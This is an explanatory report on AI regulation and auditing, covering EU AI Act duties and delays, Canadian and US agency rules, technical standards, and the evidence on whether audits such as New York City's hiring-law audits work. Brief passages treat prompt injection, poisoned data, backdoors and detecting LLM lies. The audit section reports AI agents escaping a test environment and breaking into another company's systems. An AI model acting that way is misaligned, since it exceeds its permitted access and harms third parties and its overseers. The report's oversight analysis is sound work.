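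Canada began by publishing assessments. Consultations on its directive led to calls for a full register, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*. The government launched one in November 2025 with more than 400 systems. A claimant can use the register to find out that a system exists, but needs an assessment to learn what could go wrong.

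### Attack tests and tests of human review

Neither the Canadian nor the US rules explicitly require a test under deliberate attack. OMB lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI" as a risk and requires agencies to monitor security, but none of its seven practices requires anyone to try to fool the model. Canada's questionnaire asks about the risk that people will exploit the system, and the directive requires a security risk assessment, but a department could meet both duties without testing the system on falsified inputs such as forged payslips.

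The rules also don't require agencies to measure how well officials catch the system's mistakes. Canada requires a human decision at Levels III and IV, and the US requires human oversight and training, but an official who accepts every recommendation could formally comply with either rule. The Dutch data protection authority published guidance in July 2025 on making human intervention meaningful. The authority expects the person intervening to consider all relevant factors, not only the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

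An agency could use closed cases to test whether officials catch the system's errors, so that no claimant is harmed. Suppose it gives officials 200 cases, each with a recommendation from the system, and has deliberately made 100 of the recommendations wrong. The officials reject 4 of the correct recommendations and 12 of the wrong ones. They have missed 88 of the 100 errors, although their overall rejection rate of 8% might suggest that they review the cases critically.

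If the agency finds such a result, it can change the process and repeat the test. For example, officials could record their own view before they see the recommendation. DWP's practice of hiding the risk score and mixing in control cases serves a similar purpose and costs little.

### Does self-assessment become paperwork?

Critics object that agencies have little reason to find fault with systems they want to use. The people who complete a questionnaire may depend on the project for their jobs, and a lower risk score means less work. In the US inventory, agencies listed 110 systems that they had presumed high-impact but then decided were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" of a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier US policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI played any part in a decision.

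Robodebt is the strongest evidence for the objection. The Australian government had a written legal warning and went ahead anyway, so another form would probably not have stopped it. The EU AI Act will require many public bodies to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights, and they could ignore those assessments too.

Defenders of self-assessment can reply that the paperwork matters when outsiders can read it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Canadian immigration lawyer who uses the published assessments to understand how algorithms affect his clients' cases. Reporters noticed the deleted safeguards at Homeland Security only because the department had published an earlier version. Self-assessment can also change an agency's own decision, as it did in Amsterdam, where the city stopped after measuring the model's errors in a pilot.

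The reply is convincing for assessments that contain results someone can check, but much weaker for those that contain only assurances. A claimant's lawyer could use a table of wrongful flags by age and nationality to support a legal challenge, but could do little with the statement "We tested the system for bias." Governments could therefore improve their rules without a longer questionnaire, by requiring agencies to publish test results, explain every downgrade and keep old versions online. Someone outside the agency would still have to check the published figures, which requires access to the system and its records.

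## The EU AI Act and international technical standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on the systems it classes as high-risk and will soon let public authorities inspect the documentation and test data behind them. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, rather than on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

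### Which systems are high-risk

Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, and Annex I lists the product laws.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Assessing whether a person is creditworthy or giving them a credit score | Detecting financial fraud, calculating a bank's capital requirements, scoring companies |
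| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | Car and home insurance |
| Public benefits | Deciding whether someone is eligible, or whether to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim a benefit | Narrow clerical tasks, under conditions |
| Medicine | AI in devices that need an outside assessment under device law | AI in the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers assess themselves |

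The credit entry exempts fraud detection, but the benefits entry doesn't. It is still unclear whether a model that picks benefit claims for investigation is high-risk, because choosing which claims to check is not quite the same as deciding who is eligible. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification that cover the thresholds and the role of human oversight, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

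A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts incoming letters by subject might qualify. Credit-scoring software can't, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's finances, health or behaviour. Providers that use the exemption still have to register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop this duty, but the EU's legislators kept it in a simpler form, according to the law firm Cooley.

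The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't apply to a European copy of Robodebt. Likewise, the US federal rules on high-impact AI wouldn't apply to a US copy.

### The new dates, and what changed for medical devices

The duties for the stand-alone systems covered by Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

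Systems already on the market get more time to comply. If a bank starts to use a credit model in November 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities, but in the Act that date applies only to older systems. An agency that introduces a new benefits model in 2028 therefore can't wait until 2030 to comply.

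Device manufacturers got the extra year but not the exemption they wanted. The industry association MedTech Europe had argued for a single route, with the AI requirements implemented through device law (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Machinery makers got a similar arrangement, but medical devices remain directly subject to both laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing said in May that this settled a recurring question. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess devices, argues that the choice does not change what developers have to do, because legislators would otherwise have moved the same requirements into device law.

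The double burden may still shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching duty in the AI Act. These exceptions must not reduce overall protection. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would treat medical devices like machinery. Morgan Lewis (2026) expects these reforms to add AI requirements to device law or its guidance. A manufacturer that starts its paperwork now may therefore have to reorganise it before 2028.

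### From risk management to human oversight

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked. Under the Act, a bank building a model for personal loans first has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It then reduces these risks and tests the model against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. This process might have stopped the lender that used a model for existing card customers to judge people who had never borrowed, since that misuse was easy to foresee.

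The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must suit the place and setting where people will use the system, so a bank can't test a model for Portugal only on German borrowers. The provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them.

Finding bias against an ethnic group is hard without knowing who belongs to it, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use it for this purpose if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extend this permission to deployers, so a benefits agency could check whether a vendor's model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others, though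 this provision doesn't require it to.

Before launch, the provider writes technical documentation that covers the system's purpose, design, data and tests, including signed and dated test reports, and keeps it for ten years. The system must log events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If an agency stops a payment in March and deletes its logs after the minimum period, little may remain when the claimant appeals in late September. The Act also doesn't explicitly require logs for these systems to contain the prompt or the retrieved documents.

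The Act's rules on human oversight require the system to be designed so that the people in charge can understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act, like the Canadian and US rules for public agencies, does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors these people catch.

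### Robustness without a pass mark

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those from "interaction with natural persons or other systems". The last phrase could cover an LLM that changes a correct answer when a user objects, though the Act does not mention such objections.

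The Act requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It does not name prompt injection, but hidden instructions are a kind of input designed to make a model err. The measures must prevent, detect and respond to attacks, so a provider that only ran a red-team exercise and reported the results would not comply.

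Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum attack success rate. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, along with the robustness and cybersecurity it established in tests. One vendor could declare that its software detects 90% of brain bleeds and another could declare 75%, and both could comply if they can justify their figures as appropriate for the intended use. The second product might, for example, be meant only as a backup for a radiologist who reads every scan immediately.

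A single pass mark would make little sense for products as different as credit scores and software that reads medical scans. However, how strict "appropriate" is in practice depends on who interprets it, and for a credit model that is initially someone who works for the provider.

### Duties that continue after launch

The provider needs a quality management system, which contains written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and other work on the product, and states who is responsible for what. Banks can meet most of this duty by following the financial rules on internal governance that already apply to them.

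After the sale, the provider has to collect and analyse data on how the system performs. The Commission was supposed to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan, but the 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom to adapt the plan to their product, but may make it harder for authorities to compare plans.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. These deployers must describe how they will use the system, whom it could affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and how people can complain, then send the results to the supervisory authority.

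A public hospital doesn't need a fundamental rights impact assessment for software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Public authorities have to enter a summary of their findings in the EU database, but the Act doesn't require banks to publish theirs, so a rejected loan applicant will often be able to learn less about the assessment than a benefits claimant.

### A credit model and a diagnostic device

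In a conformity assessment, someone decides whether a system meets these requirements. The table uses the bank's model and a program that detects bleeding on brain scans as examples.

| | Credit model | Brain-scan software |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Annex III lists its use | It is a medical device that needs an outside assessment |
| Who assesses it before launch | The bank | A notified body |
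| Fundamental rights assessment | Yes | No |
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The bank confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to see whether the model does too, and verifies that the development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the model in the EU database. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require assessment by an outside body. The procedure doesn't require the bank's assessors to be independent of its developers, so it falls short of the effective challenge that US supervisors expected in 2011.

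If the bank buys the model, the vendor makes these checks and the bank is only a deployer. But the bank takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of a purchased system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank that bought a marketing model and used it to refuse loans would take over these duties.

The scan software goes to a notified body, which is an organisation (often a private company) that a national authority has designated to assess products. The manufacturer can use one file of evidence and one quality management system for both laws. The notified body can examine the training and test data and demand further tests. If the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy the body, it has to run its own. The notified body has no such power over the credit model, though authorities can investigate that model after launch.

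An outside assessment still has limits. The tool in the LungIMPACT trial, for example, had a CE mark but did not significantly speed up diagnosis. Not every product with high-risk AI needs a notified body, because some product laws let manufacturers follow harmonised standards instead. Providers of systems that fall under both annexes, such as a medical device that triages emergency patients, follow the device route.

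After a substantial modification, the provider has to repeat the assessment. For a system that keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plans, but a bank that assesses its own model also approves its own planned changes.

### Presumption of conformity and the missing standards

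A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support a law. Once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference, any provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. For example, if a future standard specifies what a log should contain and a bank follows it, an authority that considers the log inadequate has to show why, whereas a bank that designs its own log has to show that it meets the Act. The presumption extends only to the requirements that a standard covers, as the Commission made clear in its 2025 request for standards.

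CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the technical standards for the AI Act through a joint committee. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October. Portail Qualité's Luxembourg data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists the main standards projects.

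| Duty | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Drafts |
| Logs, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Drafts |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |

CEN and CENELEC adopted the draft standard prEN 18286 as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that it became usable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The standard gives companies a clear way to organise their work under Article 17, the duty on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything", but a bank could follow it perfectly and still have no presumption that its model is accurate or resists attack. None of the main European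 projects on Luxembourg's list has robustness in its title, although drafts on other subjects may cover parts of it.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to publish delayed standards without a final vote if the earlier consultation had a positive result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When a standard skips the final vote, the committee addresses consultation comments only in the next version. A gap that a hospital points out in the draft might therefore remain in the published standard.

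A non-governmental organisation complained to the EU's ombudsman that private bodies were writing far-reaching rules without enough openness. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The ombudsman accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The complaint matters because the Act leaves open what counts as "appropriate" accuracy, and any more precise meaning will probably come from these bodies' committees.

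### ISO/IEC standards and NIST's framework

Vendors inside and outside Europe often advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. An auditor might check that a lender has a procedure for testing models and follows it. Certification doesn't show that any particular model passed a test, so two certified lenders may use models of very different quality.

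ISO/IEC 42001 also creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It has been under consideration for adoption as a European standard since November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, but adoption alone would not make it a harmonised standard. Its requirements overlap with those of EN 18286, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has already done some of the work EN 18286 requires. EN 18286 is tied more closely to the AI Act, which concerns the safety and rights of the people a product affects.

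Other ISO/IEC standards cover testing the system itself. The 42119 series deals with AI testing, including verification and validation. An overview of the subject exists, but Luxembourg's July list still shows the series as in development. The 24029 series, parts of which have been published, explains how to assess the robustness of neural networks. One part covers formal methods, which can give the guarantees against small changes described earlier. Many credit models are simple formulas or sets of decision trees, not neural networks, so lenders can't apply the whole series to them directly.

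A hospital will learn more about whether its scan software copes with noisy images from a test of the kind described in the 24029 series than from a 42001 certificate. The certificate is better evidence of whether the vendor is likely to repeat the test after an update. Neither provides a universal threshold for acceptable performance.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For a benefits agency, mapping would include finding out whom a model affects, and measuring would include counting wrongful flags by age group. Managing means deciding what to do about the results, and governing covers who is responsible for the other three functions. NIST doesn't certify organisations against the framework. It is now revising the framework.

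NIST's generative AI profile, a companion document from July 2024, applies the framework to models that produce text, images or other content. It suggests actions for 12 risks, including invented statements, weak information security and dependence on other companies' components. NIST wrote the profile for the 2023 framework, so the revision of the framework may eventually require changes to the profile too. Following either document does not create a presumption of conformity under EU law, but a provider could reuse the resulting test reports in its technical documentation.

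### Was the delay justified?

The European Union's main justification for the delay was that the lack of standards and national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive. Without standards, every provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" robustness meant and might have had to redo the work later. A large bank can afford that more easily than a small software company. In July, most member states were not on track to name their supervisory authorities by the August deadline, according to Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog.

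The harm from the delay falls on the people the systems judge. Suppose an error in a bank's income data leads it to wrongly refuse 1% of its 10,000 monthly applicants, and the Act's checks would have exposed the error. A 16-month delay then means 1,600 more wrongful refusals. Nobody knows how often the Act would have prevented such errors, but the figure would have to be very low for the delay to harm no one.

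Other laws give these people some protection. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that this can include a credit score on which a lender relies heavily. A new consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. Diagnostic software still has to pass an assessment under medical device law. Benefits claimants can use data protection law and the courts, but the Dutch childcare scandal showed that these can take a long time to help. Claimants may also wait longest for the Act's protection, because older public systems have until 2030 to comply.

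Delay is also much easier to justify for some duties than for others. A bank needs an agreed method to show that its model resists attack, but it doesn't need one to keep logs for six months, register the model or write down whom it could harm. The EU could have introduced those duties on time and postponed the rest. That would have meant two rounds of compliance work, and some countries would still have had no authority to receive the results. But the logs and assessments would have existed when the first complaints arrived.

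For medical devices, even the extra year may not be enough. Team-NB warns that national authorities may be unable to start designating notified bodies for AI before early 2027. The 2026 amendments let existing device assessors check AI under certain conditions, but only from 27 July 2026 until January 2028, about six months before the duties for devices apply. If too few assessors have been designated for AI by then, manufacturers may be unable to get finished products assessed.

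The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties only after it had confirmed that the standards and other tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that Parliament and the member states rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Providers can now plan around a known deadline, and slow work on standards can't postpone the duties indefinitely. But if the cybersecurity standard isn't ready by December 2027, the cybersecurity duty will apply without it, and providers will face the uncertainty that the delay was meant to remove.

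## Who carries out audits and whether audits work

A standard is of little use unless someone checks whether companies follow it. Notified bodies will check most medical AI in the EU, and banks will check their own credit models. Elsewhere, a colleague, consultant, customer or university researcher may do the checking, and any of them may call it an audit. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, warns of "audit washing", in which a weak audit makes a faulty system look trustworthy.

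### Three kinds of auditor

| | Internal reviewer | Customer or paid contractor | Outsider with no commercial tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the criteria | The organisation | Whoever writes the contract | The outsider, or a law |
| Who pays | The organisation | The customer or the vendor | Taxpayers, universities or charities |
| Who sees the result | Managers and perhaps the board | Whoever ordered the audit | Usually the public |
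| Who can force a change | Managers | A customer who can withhold payment | A regulator or court |

Internal reviewers know the system best and can stop a mistake before launch, but only if managers let them. Effective challenge in banks is meant to solve this problem. A contractor may be just as honest but could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Customers such as hospitals have more power over a vendor, but they often keep their findings confidential, so the next customer has to repeat the work.

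Outsiders such as national audit offices and academics can choose what to examine and publish what they find, but they usually can't order anyone to fix problems. Some auditors are both insiders and outsiders. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model worked at a hospital that used it, but they published their results as academics.

An auditor can be financially independent of a vendor and still share its blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, considers a fault that the organisation and an AI auditor might both miss. If they miss it with probabilities *a* and *b*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

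*ab* + *ρ*√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)].

If two systems each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 5.5%. A bank that uses an LLM to audit an agent built on the same LLM should expect the agent's and the auditor's misses to be highly correlated.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
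|---|---|---|
| Questions only | How the model answers the auditor's test cases, and how often it is wrong about each group | Whether customers get the same version |
| Logs and documents | Which version ran, what the developer tested and what staff did with the output | Whether the records are complete and true |
| Model internals | Whether internal activity reveals something the answers hide | Why the developer built the model this way |
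| Staff and training data | Where the labels came from, whether test cases leaked into training and whether managers ignored a warning | How the system will perform somewhere new |

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat the ability to query a model as the minimum. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more than queries.

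How much access, data and compute an audit needs depends on what the auditor wants to know, according to experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

In the first task, the networks estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and larger networks helped more than access to the model's internals. In the second, they had to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's real response with its response to a different input, and that access was decisive. In the third, they had to detect lies by four LLMs. Access to one layer of the LLM's internal activity was crucial, but further layers added little. For unfamiliar kinds of lie, more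 access sometimes didn't help.

The first two tasks used small artificial classifiers, and the networks learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors rarely have. The exact trade-offs won't carry over to a commercial credit model, but the result on group differences makes sense because the gap is calculated from average outputs. If a model approves about half of all applicants, an auditor who tests 100 people from each group can measure the difference in approval rates only to within about 14 percentage points. Testing 2,500 from each group narrows the margin to about 3 points, and reading the model's code is no substitute for the larger sample.

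Full access also has limited value if the company could have altered the records. *Who Audits Whom* therefore separates control over the auditor from control over the records. A hash chain helps protect the records, but if the system logged only the first half of an answer, the chain protects only that half.

Even investigations of serious incidents can be tightly restricted. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

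### A vendor's model that the customer can't inspect

Many hospitals and banks have far less access than those researchers. If a hospital buys triage software under a contract that gives it no right to see the code, the training data or the vendor's logs, an auditor it hires has no such right either. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that employers have the same problem with hiring software, because most of them lease it and neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect how it works.

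The hospital still has the software's outputs and its own patients' records. The Michigan team used these to show that Epic's sepsis model performed poorly, but to explain why, they also needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis. A bank can similarly compare a vendor's credit scores with later defaults.

The hospital can also watch for unannounced updates by running the same 200 old scans through the software every week. If an update changes 1% of answers, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will change. This works only if the software normally gives the same answer for the same scan, so it would be less useful for an LLM.

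None of this would tell the hospital whether the vendor's published accuracy came from a contaminated test, or whether the software has a backdoor. To find out, the hospital needs contractual rights, such as notice of updates, access to logs and an inspection by an auditor who promises confidentiality. A small hospital may get these only by negotiating with others. If the vendor refuses, the hospital can limit the harm, for example by setting a maximum wait for scans that the software doesn't flag. A buyer has no good basis for relying on a system that it can neither inspect nor test on its own cases.

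### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

Vendors often offer a certificate when asked for access. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The general standard bars certifiers from consulting on the systems they certify, and requires a full audit every three years and a shorter one in each year between.

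The additions mostly concern competence. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific criteria because this market is new. An auditor who can check a factory's quality procedures may not recognise leakage in a test set. The standard addresses difficulties AI raises in areas such as ethics, data quality, risk and transparency, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025) notes that accreditation bodies can use the standard to decide whether a certifier is fit for the job.

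A certifier, however good, examines the organisation's management system, as the scope published by IEC (2025) shows. If a vendor has 60 models and the certifier inspects the files of five, a hospital's scan software has about a one in 12 chance of being among them. Even if its file is inspected, the vendor may have followed its testing procedure and correctly recorded a mediocre result. The hospital should check which parts of the company the certificate covers, then ask for the test report on the version it is buying.

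### New York City's law on hiring tools

The best evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on software to select job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

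In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audits from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because some don't use the kind of software it covers, some may have hidden their audits well, and others decide that their software doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check these claims, so Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance".

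The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, so the law gives employers a reason to keep bad results private.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two findings are compatible, since a report with dozens of ratios can easily include one below 0.8.

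The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to ask about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the responsible agency. The agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

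Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. They work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The agency fully accepted 10 of 13 recommendations, but declined to look for violations beyond complaints or to investigate all 17 potential problems. It will see little evidence of violations if it waits for complaints through a helpline that loses most of them.

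Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions.

### How far the New York evidence applies elsewhere

The 5% figure does not cover banks, hospitals or benefits agencies, but some of its causes exist there too. Public administration is the closest match. An employer can decide that its software has too little influence to count, much as US federal agencies can under the "principal basis" test. New York City still relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

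Bank examiners can demand confidential documents without waiting for a complaint, so the failures of a city helpline are less relevant to banks than missing data. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race except on mortgage applications, so auditors often have to estimate it from names and addresses.

An audit of medical AI can measure errors as well as selection rates because hospitals often learn the correct diagnosis later, whereas an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. But hospitals, like employers, depend on vendors that may not be subject to the audit rule.

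### Illinois puts the duty on developers

Illinois regulates the developer instead of the user. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit duty starts a year later. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These thresholds leave less room for dispute than a test of whether software "substantially" assists a decision.

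Illinois's AI safety law requires an independent third party to audit each covered developer's compliance and assess the developer's internal controls every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

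The developer still hires the auditor, and much of the audit concerns whether the developer follows a safety framework that it wrote itself. The act also targets catastrophic risks, so an LLM developer could pass every audit even if its model gives bad advice about benefits. An agency that buys the model would still have to test it.

Experience with the EU's Digital Services Act suggests that Illinois will need to control the quality of audits under its own law. The Act requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) found that the auditors' methods were inconsistent and their technical depth varied substantially.

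### Do audits make systems safer?

The case for audits depends on four assumptions: that the criteria cover what can hurt people, that the auditor has enough access to check those criteria, that the auditor is competent and free to report failure, and that someone acts on the findings. An audit can fail if any of them is false.

Audit criteria can easily miss the harm they are meant to detect, as Local Law 144 shows. For software that scores applicants, the auditor reports how many people in each group score above the median. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women do, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.25. The law also doesn't require auditors to test whether the software finds good employees, so software that chose applicants at random would pass. Gerchick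 and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated scores as test data, which provide no information about the software.

The second premise often fails because nobody has the necessary data. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, some applicants' race or sex was missing. For example, if 45 of 100 women and half of the men advance, the ratio is 0.9. But suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If they were all women and all advanced, it would be 1.27. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the audits' ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was still high, at 28%.

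Access is an even greater obstacle in audits of the most advanced AI developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

On the third premise, Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor in their sample issued "passed" verdicts even where most applicants' demographic data were missing, and they found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. Clients may have suppressed bad results, so this doesn't prove that the auditor was biased. A 2013 experiment by Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, cited by Wright and colleagues, provides better evidence. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported figures just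 below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence for audits in general, because it shows that honest audits changed what factories did. But the factories faced a legal limit that a regulator could enforce, and a second team could repeat each measurement. An audit of an LLM that summarises benefit claims often has neither advantage.

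The fourth premise fails most clearly in New York. Local Law 144 itself doesn't ban software with a low ratio, however low, though other discrimination law applies. The audits may still have had some effect, since one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in the city. Whether this helped applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters are, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

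### Lessons from financial auditing

Supporters of AI audits often point out that companies already let financial auditors, whom they pay, inspect their books. Investors rely on these audits because the law defines what accounts must contain and gives auditors access to them. Financial auditors can also confirm a company's cash balance with its bank, whereas no third party can confirm what an AI developer says about its training data.

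Financial auditing also needed reform. When the US energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting such services and creating a public board, the PCAOB, to inspect auditors. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the board found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board selects many audits because they are risky, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. Even so, two decades of oversight haven't made audits reliably thorough, although investors would know much less about the problem without the inspections.

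Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. Some of them work for organisations that test AI models and might gain business from such a system. They also call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Accreditation alone would address auditors' competence but leave clients in control of their fees, and the Gujarat results suggest that how auditors are paid matters.

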